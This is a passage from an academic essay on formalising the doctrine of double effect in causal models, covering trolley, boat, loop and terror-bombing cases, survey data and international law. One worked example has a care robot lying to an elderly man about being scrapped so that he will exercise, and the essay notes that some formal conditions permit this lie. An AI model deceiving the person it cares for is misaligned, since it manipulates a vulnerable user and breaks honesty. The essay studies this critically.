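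Intention sets can separate cases that have identical equations. If someone turns the switch because he hates the person on the side track, *d* belongs in his intention set and condition 2 forbids the act. The program of Berreby and colleagues could not make this distinction. But someone has to write the intention sets, and the definition allows them to omit an effect the agent relies on. In the means model above, the agent relies on the death but the set {a, s} omits it, so only condition 4 forbids the action.

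### The care robot's lie

Lindner and colleagues apply the conditions to a robot that looks after an elderly man, Mr. Smith, and is supposed to get him to exercise and eat well. He is unmotivated. The robot tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. This is false, but he believes it and starts to exercise. With names in place of the original symbols, the equations are:

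- belief := lie
- motivated := belief
- exercises := motivated
- healthy := exercises

The false belief has a utility of −1 and health +5. The robot intends only the lie and Mr. Smith's health. The act of lying has a utility of 0 in this version, the robot intends something good and nothing bad, and the total is 4, so conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5 hold. If we force the false belief to be absent, however, the motivation, the exercise and the health are absent too. The belief is a but-for cause of the good result, so condition 4 forbids the lie. The software records which condition failed, so the team's robot, Immanuel, can give this as its reason.

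Now change one equation. Suppose Mr. Smith is lonely, and what gets him out of his chair is having someone talk to him about exercise at all. He believes the story about the junkyard, but he would have exercised without believing it. The second equation becomes:

motivated := lie

Every fact has the same value as before, so someone watching the household would see no difference. If the robot lies, Mr. Smith has a false belief, feels motivated, exercises and is healthy. If it refrains, none of this happens. But if the robot lies and we force the false belief to be absent, he still exercises, so the belief is now a side effect and the five conditions permit the lie.

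Oddly, the lie becomes permissible in the altered case, where it is pointless because an honest conversation would presumably have had the same result. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s version of the doctrine avoids this by requiring an agent who can get the good effect without the bad one to do so. Lindner and colleagues' conditions include no such requirement, since they apply to each action without regard to the alternatives. If we add an honest action, *talk*, and let motivated := lie ∨ talk, the lie still passes all five conditions. The utilitarian principle would reject it, because lying scores 4 and honest talk scores 5. So would the library's Pareto principle, which rules out an option if another is no worse in any respect and better in at least one. A sixth condition that compares each action with less harmful options would fix this.

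The flip also depends on which part of the lie the model treats as bad. Lindner and colleagues offer an alternative that assigns the −1 to the act of lying itself. The lie then fails condition 1, so changing the equation for motivation cannot make it permissible.

Condition 4 also ignores the size of the harm and the benefit, so it would forbid the original lie even if the benefit were 500 instead of 5. In an earlier version of the paper on Kant, Bentzen and Lindner (2017) accept that double effect, strictly speaking, never allows a negative means, and they contrast it with Kant's principle, which lets someone have a leg amputated to survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, uses surgeons who amputate limbs as an example of people who may cause harm as a means. It also describes the doctrine as a principle about grave harms such as death, and an old man's mistaken belief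 about a robot's future is hardly a grave harm. The verdict on the lie is therefore good evidence of how the model handles a causal chain, but much weaker evidence that the doctrine forbids such lies.

### The overloaded boat

In Lindner and colleagues' other new case, a boat carrying four people is about to sink under their weight. If the crew throws the heaviest person into the sea, he dies and the other three live. Otherwise all four drown. The equations are:

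- sinks := ¬throw
- man dies := throw ∨ sinks
- three die := sinks

The man's death has a utility of −1 and his survival +1, while the deaths of the three have a utility of −3 and their survival +3. The crew intends to throw the man overboard and to save the three. The doctrine's five conditions permit throwing him overboard.

This looks like the footbridge case, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to violate condition 4. They explain that throwing the man overboard does not cause his death in the but-for sense. If we force *throw* to be false, the boat sinks and he dies anyway. His death is therefore not a direct consequence of the action, so the conditions do not cover it. The direct consequences are that the boat stays afloat and that the three survive, for a total of 3.

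The model also supports this verdict for a reason that doesn't depend on whether he would have died anyway. Suppose the crew throws the man overboard and we set his death to false, perhaps because a passing ship picks him up. The boat still floats, because *sinks* depends only on whether the crew threw him, so his absence from the boat, not his death, saves the others.

We can test which reason matters by removing one and keeping the other. Suppose the man has a one-person raft that he could use if the boat sank, but could not reach if the crew threw him into the water. Now man dies := throw, so throwing him causes his death. The total falls to −1 + 3 = 2 but stays positive, and his death still does nothing to keep the boat afloat. The conditions permit the throw, so the published explanation isn't needed for the verdict.

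Removing the other reason gives a worse result. Suppose a patient will be dead by morning whatever anyone does. A surgeon can kill him now and use his organs to save five people, but if he dies in the night the organs will be useless. The act of killing has a utility of 0, as throwing the man overboard does, and the equation for the rescue is saved := kill ∧ dead by morning. If we set the death to false, the rescue fails, so the death is a but-for cause of the rescue. But the patient is dead by morning under either option, so his death is not a direct consequence of the killing. Condition 4 therefore doesn't count it, the total is 5, and the conditions permit the surgeon to kill him for his organs, even though this is a very clear case of harm as a means.

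A different choice of facts reverses the verdict, which depends uncomfortably on the time of day the model uses. Suppose the surgeon would operate in the evening, and the patient would otherwise live until just before dawn. If the model records "dead by midnight" instead, the killing causes that fact, the rescue depends on it, and condition 4 forbids the operation.

The fault lies in the but-for test. Lindner and Bentzen concede that it fails when one cause takes effect before another that would have had the same result, as when someone shoots a man who is about to die of poison. Wright's definition of a cause, which Sarmiento and colleagues adopt, handles such cases better, and they note that other researchers have already expressed it in structural equations. If the model counted the surgeon as a cause of the patient's death, condition 4 would forbid the killing. The model would still permit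 the crew to throw the man overboard, because his death would still be of no use to the others.

People seem to respond to whether a victim would have died anyway. Kuhnert and colleagues point out that in the boat case, the one person who dies if the crew acts is also among the four who die if it doesn't, whereas the trolley switch kills someone who was otherwise safe. They showed 60 people pairs of dilemmas and asked which decision was harder, given the aim of saving lives. Forty-four found the trolley harder than the boat. Thirty-eight found the boat easier than a case in which doctors can save triplets only by a treatment that kills the mother. The questions were about difficulty, not permissibility, and the boat was the only case tested in which the victims overlap, so something else about it may explain the result. The result also doesn't show that a death should count for nothing because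 it would have happened anyway.

### When observing every action is not enough

In the three-fact pair, the models disagree only about situations in which the agent acts and the person lives, or the agent refrains and the person dies anyway. Neither of the two available options produces such a situation, but an additional option might. If someone could give the technician insulated boots and then press the button, the trolley would stop in one wiring and run on in the other. The limit therefore applies to a fixed list of actions, none of which produces the act without the death or the death without the act.

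More data about the same actions won't help a robot distinguish the side-effect model from the means model. Lindner and colleagues let a robot assign probabilities to several models and update those probabilities as evidence comes in. In their example, a robot doesn't know whether people value cakes, deaths, both or neither, so it starts with a probability of 0.25 for each possibility. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a killing, it gives 0.64 to the model in which only cakes are good. If the same robot instead starts with 0.5 for each of the side-effect and means models and watches the agent act a thousand times, the probabilities stay at 0.5, because each outcome is equally likely under both models. The robot's confidence that the action is permissible also stays at 0.5. Lindner and colleagues leave uncertainty about causes and intentions to future work.

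The problem persists when outcomes involve chance. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. They construct two causal models that agree, for each treatment, on how often every combination of blood pressure and health occurs. Then they suppose that another drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at a single value. Their equations imply that treatment A now succeeds for 80% of patients and treatment B for 20% in one model, while A succeeds for 40% and B for 80% in the other. Someone who had seen the results of both treatments in unlimited numbers of patients still could not say which to prefer once blood pressure was fixed.

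Experimenters who study people have long faced this problem. They use the term *mediator* for a fact that lies between a treatment and an outcome, as the death lies between the act and the rescue. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) discusses a study in which a news story with a negative tone and a picture of a Latino man made readers both more anxious and more opposed to immigration. Assigning the stories at random shows that the story affected both, but not that the anxiety caused the opposition. Imai and colleagues prove that when the mediator and outcome are each true or false, such an experiment can never establish even whether the average effect through the mediator is positive or negative, because the range of possible values always includes zero.

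Researchers often handle this by assuming that, among similar people who received the same treatment, the mediator varies as if at random. That assumption can't hold in the three-fact pair, where the mediator never varies because the person dies every time the agent acts. If the shock sometimes failed to kill the technician, those occasions would be informative, as long as whatever saved him had no separate effect on the trolley.

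Even with that assumption, some questions about individuals stay open. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, ask what fraction of people a treatment harms through a mediator, such as a drug's toxic side effects. The answer depends on how the same person would have fared in situations that can't both occur, so a randomized trial gives only a range. In one of their examples, a treatment leaves everyone exactly as well off as before, so the overall outcomes show no harm. Yet the treatment's direct effect harms half the people, and its effect through the mediator offsets that harm. For the other half, the effect through the mediator does the harm and the direct effect offsets it.

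Imai and colleagues' remedy is to manipulate the mediator as well as the treatment, which is the experimental counterpart of forcing a fact to be false. For Mr. Smith, this would mean letting the robot tell its lie and then having a neighbor assure him that nobody will scrap it. If he keeps exercising, the false belief was probably not what motivated him. But the manipulation must affect the outcome only through the mediator, and the neighbor's visit might itself encourage a lonely man to exercise.

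## The looped track, where a person or a weight stops the trolley

The switch and footbridge cases differ in more than whether the victim is used as a means. On the footbridge, the agent also pushes someone with his own hands and creates a new danger instead of redirecting an existing one. Comparing two looped-track cases removes these differences. Both have the same switch, the same side track and one death, but in one the victim's body stops the trolley before it reaches the five, and in the other a weight behind him stops it.

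### Thomson's loop

Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *The Trolley Problem* (1985), extended the side track so that it curves back toward the five. The person on it is heavy enough to stop the trolley. If he were not there, the trolley would go around the loop and kill the five. As on the footbridge, the five survive if the trolley is turned only because it hits someone, so the doctrine seems to forbid turning it. Thomson thought turning it was permissible, since an extra bit of track could hardly make a moral difference, and concluded that we should give up the doctrine.

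Thomson's description leaves the layout ambiguous, and Pruss (2023) points out that in one version the loop is symmetric. If the five were absent in that version, a trolley on the main track would run around the loop and hit the one person from behind. The one person is safe only because the five would stop the trolley first. *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem* (Otsuka 2008) reports Michael Costa's argument that this partly explains why turning the trolley is permissible. Otsuka removes the complication by stipulating that without the five, the trolley would continue harmlessly along the main track.

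### Ned and Oscar

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, tested two versions of the loop. In both, a switch can temporarily turn a runaway train onto a side track, where hitting a heavy object will slow the train and give five men time to escape. The heavy object is a man in Ned's case and a weight with a man standing in front of it in Oscar's.

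Suppose that the man in Oscar's case is too light to slow the train himself, which the original text does not specify. The record is then the same for both agents:

| Step | switch thrown | man struck | man alive | train slowed | five alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

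A record of pushes or of which track the trolley takes distinguishes the switch case from the footbridge case, but not Ned's case from Oscar's. "The train has hit a heavy object" is true in both of their cases, because Ned's heavy object is the man. "Something is standing behind the man" is true only in Oscar's case, but it would also be true in Ned's if an empty cardboard box stood behind the man. The distinction depends on whether the thing behind the man would slow the train on its own, which is a causal claim.

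### How many people permitted each action

Hauser and colleagues collected their answers on a website, the Moral Sense Test, between September 2003 and January 2004. About 5,000 visitors from 120 countries responded to the four dilemmas in the paper, though most came from English-speaking countries. Each visitor read three dilemmas and one control case, which the site selected at random from 19 scenarios, and judged whether each action was morally permissible.

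The researchers excluded the 2.7% of visitors who approved of a needless death in a control case, and six who answered too quickly to have read the text. For the main comparison, they used only the first scenario each person saw, so that earlier scenarios could not influence the answers.

| Case | Role of the harm | Share who permitted the action |
|---|---|---|
| Denise turns the train onto a side track | Side effect | 89% |
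| Frank shoves a man off a footbridge | Means | 11% |
| Ned turns the train toward a heavy man | Means | 56% |
| Oscar turns the train toward a man in front of a weight | Side effect | 72% |

The gap is 78 percentage points between Denise and Frank, but 16 between Ned and Oscar. Each comparison involved about 2,600 people, and both differences are statistically significant. The effect sizes are 0.78 and 0.17, on a scale where 0 means the case makes no difference to the answers and 1 means it determines them completely.

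The smaller gap is the better measure of the means condition, because it can't come from physical contact or from creating a new threat. It suggests that other factors cause most of the difference between the switch and the footbridge. But we can't measure their effect by subtracting 16 from 78, because using someone as a means may matter more to people when it also involves shoving him.

The doctrine correctly predicts the direction of the difference between people's judgments of the two cases, but not the majority's verdict on Ned. It forbids what he does, while 56% of participants permitted it. The less strict secular versions fit the results better, because some people could think that saving five lives justifies harm as a means while others do not.

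This also weakens some claims in the formal literature. Pereira and Saptawijaya list the loop as a case that people judge impermissible, based on an earlier summary by John Mikhail, and count their program's matching result as a success. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* cites the study by Hauser and colleagues as showing that participants' choices adhered to the doctrine, but that claim is too strong for Ned's case.

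Only 5.8% of people who saw both cases in one session gave different answers for Ned and Oscar, perhaps because the texts are so similar. The researchers therefore contacted people who had seen one of the cases and had either condemned Ned's action or permitted Oscar's. These people judged the other case an average of 20 weeks after the first. Of the 207 who replied, 33% permitted Oscar's action and condemned Ned's. That figure doesn't apply to people in general, because everyone in the group had already given one of the two answers the doctrine predicts. Some may also have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the weight.

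Hauser and colleagues asked these people to explain the difference and excluded answers that were blank or added assumptions to the story. Of the 23 answers that remained, only three named any factual difference between the cases. The researchers conclude that people can apply the principle without being aware of it.

Judgments about the loop may not be stable enough to support either side. *Quoth the philosopher* (Improbable Research, 2013) describes a later experiment in which S. Matthew Liao and three colleagues found that these judgments vary with the context in which people consider the case. They argue that this undermines the judgments as evidence. If they are right, Thomson's argument against the doctrine is weaker, because it relies on the intuition that turning the trolley is permissible.

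### Running the two tests on the loop

Under the entity-removal test, we delete the man from each case. In Ned's case, nothing then slows the train and it kills the five, so the harm to the man is a means. In Oscar's case, the weight still stops the train and the five escape, so the harm is a side effect.

As before, the test works only if the theory has a separate formula for each position. The participants read that a man was standing in front of a heavy object. If the theory expressed this in a single formula, the test would wrongly classify the harm in Oscar's case as a means.

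The but-for test needs only a few equations:

| | Ned | Oscar |
|---|---|---|
| The man is hit | hit := turn | hit := turn |
| The train slows | slowed := hit | slowed := turn |
| The five escape | saved := slowed | saved := slowed |

Suppose that the agent turns the train and we force *hit* to be false, as if the man jumped clear. Ned's train doesn't slow and the five die, whereas Oscar's train still runs into the weight. By this test too, the harm is a means only in Ned's case. The harm here is the collision, which Hauser and colleagues call battery, rather than the death. This choice matters because a heavy man who survived the collision would slow the train just as well.

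The program of Berreby and colleagues could not distinguish the cases without a change. Under its rules, a train stops when it hits anyone, so even a light man would stop Oscar's train before it reached the weight. The program would then treat the collision as what saved the five and forbid both actions.

### Kamm's doctrine of triple effect

The philosopher Frances Kamm tried to revise the doctrine so that it permits turning the trolley in Thomson's loop but still forbids the push. Her doctrine of triple effect distinguishes acting *in order to* bring about a harm from acting *because* the harm will occur. An agent who acts because of a harm relies on it but, according to Kamm, does not necessarily intend it.

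*The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) presents Kamm's argument, which starts with the example of a party. The hosts want to have fun, but they would not hold the party if they had to clean up alone. They expect their friends to feel indebted and help. They hold the party because their friends will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way.

Kamm sees the same structure in the loop. Turning the trolley removes the threat to the five from the front but creates a new one, because the trolley would then come around the loop and reach them from the other direction. The man on the track happens to block this new threat. Hitting him therefore removes an objection to turning the trolley, much as the friends' help removes an objection to the party, but hitting him is not the agent's goal.

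Kamm denies that the agent must intend to hit the man just because she would not turn the trolley if it were going to miss him. The hosts would also cancel the party if their friends were not going to feel indebted, yet Kamm thinks they do not intend the indebtedness. She relies instead on Michael Bratman's account of intention. As she interprets it, someone who intends a result looks for means to it, tries another way if the first fails, and avoids forming intentions that conflict with it.

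Kamm argues that the agent in the loop need not search for ways to get the man hit. If the trolley were going to jump over him, she might refuse to give it the extra push that would make it hit him. She could also turn the trolley and then try to get him out of the way, even though the five would die if she succeeded.

Liao first objects that Kamm misdescribes the agent's goal. Having fun is a plausible goal for a party, but nobody at the switch wants only to stop the trolley from hitting the five *from the front*, since a collision from behind would be just as deadly. The agent's goal is to keep the trolley from hitting them at all, and hitting the man is a means to that. Kamm's account fits Ned's case even less well, because the text describes a temporary detour and doesn't mention a threat from a second direction.

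Liao also argues that Kamm's conditions for intention are too strict. In one example, a woman's mortal enemy asks her to pass a tray of nuts, unaware that they contain something that will kill him. She notices the opportunity and passes the tray. She did not look for ways to kill him and would not try again if he decided not to eat, but she still intends his death when she passes the tray.

Even if Kamm's distinction holds, it may not matter morally. In another of Liao's examples, someone invites a very wealthy friend to an expensive restaurant, wanting only a pleasant evening but counting on the friend to insist on paying. The host is taking advantage of the friend, even though making him pay is not the purpose of the invitation. In the loop, the agent takes advantage of the man's position on the track, and the man, unlike the friend, gains nothing.

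Otsuka doubts that anyone can find a moral difference between the loop and the footbridge. He describes a case of Derek Parfit's in which the loop is empty at first. The trolley, as it goes around, presses a lever that drops a person from a bridge into its path. Parfit reported that Kamm considered it permissible to turn the trolley even here. The case is very close to the footbridge, since the agent's action makes someone fall in front of the trolley and the five survive because it hits him. Kamm raises problems for triple effect and does not endorse it without qualification.

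### Why the formal version also permits the push

In the formal system of *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, triple effect amounts to dropping F4 (the condition on means) and keeping the other conditions, including F3b (the condition on bad intentions). The paper's simulations cover the switch and the push but not the loop. The table adds the two loop cases, assuming that the agent's intentions come from the same rule as in the simulations and that the benefit is large enough in every case.

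| Case | F3b | F4 | Verdict with F4 | Verdict without F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Holds | Holds | Permitted | Permitted |
| Push | Holds | Fails | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Loop, man slows the train | Holds | Fails | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Loop, weight slows the train | Holds | Holds | Permitted | Permitted |

Dropping F4 permits the loop, as Kamm wanted, but it also permits the push. The push and the loop in which the man slows the train have the same result on every condition, so no subset of these conditions can permit one and forbid the other. F3b does not help because the system never derives an intention to use the man.

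We could strengthen F3b with a rule that an agent intends whatever she uses as a means. The push would then fail F3b, but so would the loop, and triple effect would give the same verdicts as double effect.

A rule closer to Kamm's account would apply the means test only to the agent's primary goal. Suppose the goal in Thomson's loop is "the trolley does not hit the five from the front". If we remove the man from the loop, turning the trolley still achieves this goal, so hitting him is not a means to it. On the footbridge, removing the man lets the trolley hit the five from the front, so hitting him is a means, and the rule separates the two cases. But if the goal is "the trolley does not hit the five", turning the trolley in the loop becomes impermissible again. The verdict therefore depends on the choice of goal that Liao criticizes, which the programmer has to make before running the test.

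Pereira and Saptawijaya's program for triple effect uses a different rule. If a man is already on the loop, the program turns the trolley. If the loop is empty, the agent could turn the trolley and then shove a man onto the track, but the program forbids this because the agent would be placing him there to be hit. They write that triple effect also forbids the push from the footbridge. As printed, however, the rule covers only outcomes labeled as placing someone on the loop, and the footbridge program uses a different label, so the programmer would have to extend the rule to cover the push.

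If the vocabulary records when an agent places someone in the trolley's path, a temporal formula can forbid this without referring to intentions. Parfit's lever is a difficult case for such a rule. If dropping someone by way of the lever counts as placing him, the rule forbids an action that Kamm reportedly permits. Otherwise, it allows an agent to drop people in front of trolleys as long as the trolley presses the lever.

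## Two bombers who drop the same bombs

Ned's case and Oscar's differ in what slows the train. Philosophers who write about war discuss a pair of cases in which even the causes match. Two pilots bomb the same target and kill the same children, and only their plans differ.

McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, describes two pilots fighting for the same just cause. Each bombs a military facility, which also destroys the children's hospital beside it. The strategic bomber, whom McMahan calls the tactical bomber, wants to destroy the facility because its loss will cripple the enemy's army. He foresees the children's deaths but does not intend them. The terror bomber hits the facility only because that is the best way to cause an explosion large enough to demolish the hospital. He wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy's government into surrender.

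The best-known version is Michael Bratman's, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reprints. His terror bomber plans to bomb a school, and his strategic bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant next to a school. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, points out that these pilots may not face the same choice, since Bratman says they have different options. If the terror bomber has no plant to hit, the raids could be distinguished by a record of which buildings were destroyed.

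To match the two cases, suppose that the facility is a munitions factory and that bombing it leaves the enemy army short of munitions and kills children, whose deaths break public morale. Both pilots know this, and neither can destroy the factory without killing the children. The record of the bombs, the factory, the children, public morale and the surrender is then the same for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the standard view that the doctrine permits the strategic raid if it is proportionate and forbids the terror raid.

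### Bratman's three tests

Bratman holds that people treat a result they intend differently from one they merely expect. They work out how to bring it about, they reject other plans that would get in its way, and they adjust their conduct to secure it. Di Nucci quotes his examples, which the table applies to the children's deaths:

| Test | Terror bomber | Strategic bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Does he have to work out how to cause the deaths? | Yes. He considers what time of day to attack and which bombs will kill the children. | No. He considers only how to destroy the factory. |
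| Does he reject plans that would prevent the deaths? | Yes. He won't order a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the children. | No. The evacuation would not interfere with his plan. |
| Does he adjust his conduct to secure the deaths? | Yes. If he learns in midair that the children have moved, he tries to take his bombs there. | No. He bombs the factory as planned. |

The tests give the opposite result for the loss of the munitions. Suppose the enemy secretly replaces them with fuel that would explode just as violently but is useless to its army. Only the terror bomber would still have a reason to fly.

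If a flight goes as expected, nobody moves the children or the munitions, so the record does not show these differences. The tests concern what a pilot intends on this flight, not what he would be willing to do on another. Bratman allows that the strategic bomber might bomb a school if he had no other way to weaken the enemy.

Computer scientists have used the same account to design artificial agents. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* analyzes the three roles formally by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. In principle, a program could therefore infer an agent's intentions from its plans instead of relying on a list written by hand.

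### One set of equations for both pilots

In the causal agency models of Lindner and colleagues, the two raids have the same equations:

- factory destroyed := drop
- children die := factory destroyed
- morale breaks := children die
- victory := factory destroyed ∨ morale breaks

The last equation makes either route sufficient for victory. If victory required both, the ∨ ("or") would become ∧ ("and"). Let the children's deaths have a utility of −10, victory +100 and everything else 0. The strategic bomber intends to drop the bombs, destroy the factory and win. The terror bomber intends all of this plus the deaths and the loss of morale.

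Three of the five conditions for double effect hold for both pilots. Dropping the bombs is not bad in itself, each pilot intends something good, and the total utility is 90. The other two conditions give these results:

| | Either route is enough: strategic | Either route is enough: terror | Victory requires both: strategic | Victory requires both: terror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm is intended (condition 2) | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
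| No harm is a means (condition 4) | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Verdict | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

To check condition 4, we have the pilot drop the bombs but set "children die" to false, so the enemy's morale holds. If either losing the factory or losing morale is enough for the enemy's defeat, the loss of the factory still brings victory, so the deaths are not a but-for cause of it. If victory requires both losses, the enemy fights on, so the deaths are a but-for cause.

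Changing the numbers or the equations can't make condition 4 separate the pilots. Suppose two models differ only in their intention lists. The equations don't mention intentions, so every fact has the same value in both models, before and after any intervention. Any formula that doesn't refer to intentions, such as conditions 1, 4 and 5, is therefore true in both models or false in both. Condition 3 refers to intentions, but both pilots satisfy it by intending victory, so only condition 2 can separate them.

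The strategic bomber's list is hard to believe if he knows that victory requires both the factory's destruction and the children's deaths. If victory is his only reason to fly, he would have to call off the raid when the hospital emptied, or follow the children as the terror bomber does. Condition 4 forbids the raid even though his list omits the deaths.

When either route is enough, condition 4 offers no such protection. If a programmer mistakenly gave the terror bomber the strategic bomber's list, the terror bomber would pass all five conditions, so the verdict depends entirely on whether the list is right.

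An experiment on the world would not distinguish the pilots either, though it could have helped in the technician's case. Evacuating the hospital would show what the deaths contribute to victory, but the result would be the same whichever pilot flew.

The pilots might respond differently if they heard about the evacuation before takeoff. The model leaves this out because actions have no equations, but we could add one for each pilot's action. The terror bomber's might be drop := children present, and the strategic bomber's might be drop := munitions present. The two cases would then have different equations. But if each pilot would accept the other's plan as second best, both would have the same equation, drop := munitions present ∨ children present.

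### The merged rule gives both pilots the same verdict

The program of Berreby and colleagues merges the conditions on means and intention and has no list of intentions, so it must give both pilots the same verdict. That verdict depends on how the programmer describes the benefit of victory.

Suppose the surrender restores the safety of people in an occupied town, and safety is on the program's list of rights. The surrender is then a desirable event. The hospital's collapse is an undesirable event that leads to the loss of morale and then to the surrender. One of the program's rules forbids any action that leads to a desirable event through an undesirable one, so it forbids both raids. The munitions shortage would have been enough to bring about the surrender, but that doesn't change the result, just as Billy's spare rock didn't.

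Now suppose the surrender is good because it prevents the enemy's next attack. The hospital's collapse leads to the surrender, but the surrender is what prevents the attack, so the program's rule does not cover the raids, just as it did not cover the technician's death. The program now permits both pilots to fly, as long as the raid is proportionate.

The first description also makes the verdict on the strategic bomber depend on how the war happens to end. McMahan imagines a pilot who plans to win by crippling the enemy's army, but whose raid causes so much terror that the enemy surrenders first. He agrees with Judith Jarvis Thomson that this is no reason to think the raid was impermissible. McMahan argues that a means is more than a cause because an agent uses it, or could use it, for a purpose.

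### The objection that intention is irrelevant to permissibility

Some philosophers think the two raids should receive the same verdict. In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) imagines a pilot who asks whether he may drop his bombs. She argues that it would be bizarre to tell him that the answer depends on what he would intend, as if he had to look inside himself to find out. The reasons for and against the raid are facts about the world, such as how many people will die and what their deaths will achieve, and these are the same whatever he intends.

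Scanlon gives a similar example in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), which Wołk quotes in *Thomas M. Scanlon’s Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2025). An air force commander asks the prime minister about a raid that will destroy a munitions plant and kill civilians, probably weakening support for the war. Scanlon finds it implausible that the prime minister should answer by asking which of these effects the commander intends.

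Scanlon also explains why the doctrine can seem right. In *Intention and Permissibility*, he distinguishes using a moral principle to decide what to do from using it to judge how someone made a decision. We can criticize a pilot for reasoning badly if he counts children's deaths as a reason in favor of a raid, but the raid may still have been permissible.

If Thomson and Scanlon are right, a rule about permissible actions does not need the intention list for this pair. It can permit or forbid both raids based on the facts they share. A system that also judged the pilots' characters or assigned blame would still need information about their intentions.

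Another objection, from Di Nucci, is that the terror bomber has no need to aim at the deaths if both pilots believe that destroying the factory would also weaken the enemy. Di Nucci suggests that we condemn him for choosing the worse of two equally effective means, and that this explains our reaction without the doctrine. But neither pilot can destroy the factory without killing the children. The terror bomber is therefore choosing between two reasons for the same raid, and criticizing that choice is hard to separate from criticizing his intention.

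The pilots might instead have different beliefs, with each thinking that only his own plan will work. Di Nucci argues that the strategic bomber might have done what the terror bomber did if he had shared the terror bomber's beliefs, so we have no reason to think better of him. A defender can reply that the doctrine judges what each pilot did, not what he would have done with other beliefs.

### The defenders' replies

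McMahan answers Thomson by distinguishing two questions. A pilot who has not yet decided what to do has no settled intention, and can ask what the reasons are. The terror bomber already has his reason, so he may be asking whether he is allowed to act on it. McMahan thinks we can tell him no, because frightening the enemy does not justify killing children. This makes the advice less strange, but it does not show that a bad reason makes the raid itself wrong. Thomson could agree that the terror bomber's reason is bad and still say he may drop the bombs.

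Scanlon also argues that permissibility applies only to things people can choose, and that nobody can simply choose to see something as a reason. McMahan replies with the example of someone who could easily save a stranger's life. The only reason to do so is that the stranger needs help, and this person doesn't see that as a reason. By Scanlon's argument, he could not choose the rescue and so could not be wrong to refuse it, which McMahan thinks is clearly false. People can deliberate about what counts as a reason, and we can blame them for doing it badly.

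Another argument against the doctrine is that the victims have no special complaint. Frances Kamm holds that people who may permissibly be killed as a side effect have no right that the pilot act for a better reason. Warren Quinn disagrees, arguing that rights protect people more strongly against intended harm than against foreseen harm. McMahan supports Quinn with a case in which a bystander may let a murder happen because preventing it would break several of his bones. The bystander decides to kill the victim before the murderer does, so that the victim's organs will be fit to save several other people. McMahan thinks the victim still has a right not to be killed by the bystander, even though he would die anyway. If so, a fact about the agent can matter even when the victim's fate is the same. But the case concerns the difference between killing and letting die, so it supports Quinn's view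 only by analogy.

The difference between strategic and terror bombing may be causal instead. Scanlon's account permits killing civilians in war only when the attack brings a military advantage and meets further conditions, such as proportionality, so it forbids an attack that works only through terror. McMahan tests this account with an "eliminationist" bomber, whose enemy must surrender if public support for its war falls below a set level. The pilot ends the war by killing enough of its supporters, without spreading terror. McMahan argues that Scanlon has no good reason to forbid this raid if he permits the strategic one.

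The formal means condition does forbid it, since the equation is victory := supporters die. Scanlon could adopt such a causal condition, but McMahan doubts that causation could matter so much on its own. He thinks the means condition matters because someone who uses a harm as a means intends that harm.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whose cases Wołk quotes, challenges Scanlon's explanation that the doctrine seems right because people confuse bad reasoning with a wrong act. One pilot bombs civilians only to end the war and save lives, ignoring the money he would make. Another bombs a munitions factory only for the money and doesn't care about the civilians he will kill. The second pilot's reasoning seems worse, but many people would still think that only the first raid is impermissible. If so, the confusion alone doesn't explain their judgment. Wołk sides with Scanlon, but only against an absolute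 version of the doctrine, and notes that the defenders he discusses hold more moderate versions.

These replies answer particular objections better than they explain why intention should matter. *Intention, Character, and Double Effect* proposes that it matters because people have a closer relation to the effects they intend than to those they merely foresee. McMahan relies instead on how well the doctrine fits firm beliefs about war and terrorism, and concedes that he might not have made intention relevant if he were designing morality from scratch. The intuition itself is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that people widely accept the usual verdicts on the bombers, but Di Nucci reports that his own experiments found no evidence of the supposed moral difference.

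McMahan's view also allows different verdicts on two people in the same raid. Suppose a commander has good reason to destroy the factory, but his only competent pilot wants to kill the children. McMahan thinks the commander may send him, even though the pilot acts impermissibly by flying with that aim. A formal rule that followed this view would need a separate intention list for each person.

### Attacks on civilians and incidental deaths in law

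The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court, treats intentional attacks on civilians separately from attacks that harm them incidentally. Article 8(2)(b)(i) makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting, even if the attack would bring a large military advantage. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that the incidental harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

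This resembles the doctrine's distinction between means and side effects. But the first provision concerns the target of an attack, and both pilots drop their bombs on a munitions factory. Since the damage would be the same, a prosecutor could convict the terror bomber under that provision only by showing, from evidence such as his orders or messages, that the children were his real target. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, covers his raid more directly, because it prohibits violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians.

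The customary rules that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes from the International Committee of the Red Cross also require attackers to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The strategic bomber could warn the hospital and still carry out his plan, provided the warning did not help the enemy defend the factory. The terror bomber could not, because an evacuation would remove the people he wants to kill. The duty to warn therefore works much like Bratman's second test, though only when a warning is possible.

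If a programmer copied the legal definition of intent into the causal model, condition 2 would forbid both raids, including the strategic one. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Both pilots know the children will die, so this definition would put the deaths on both intention lists.

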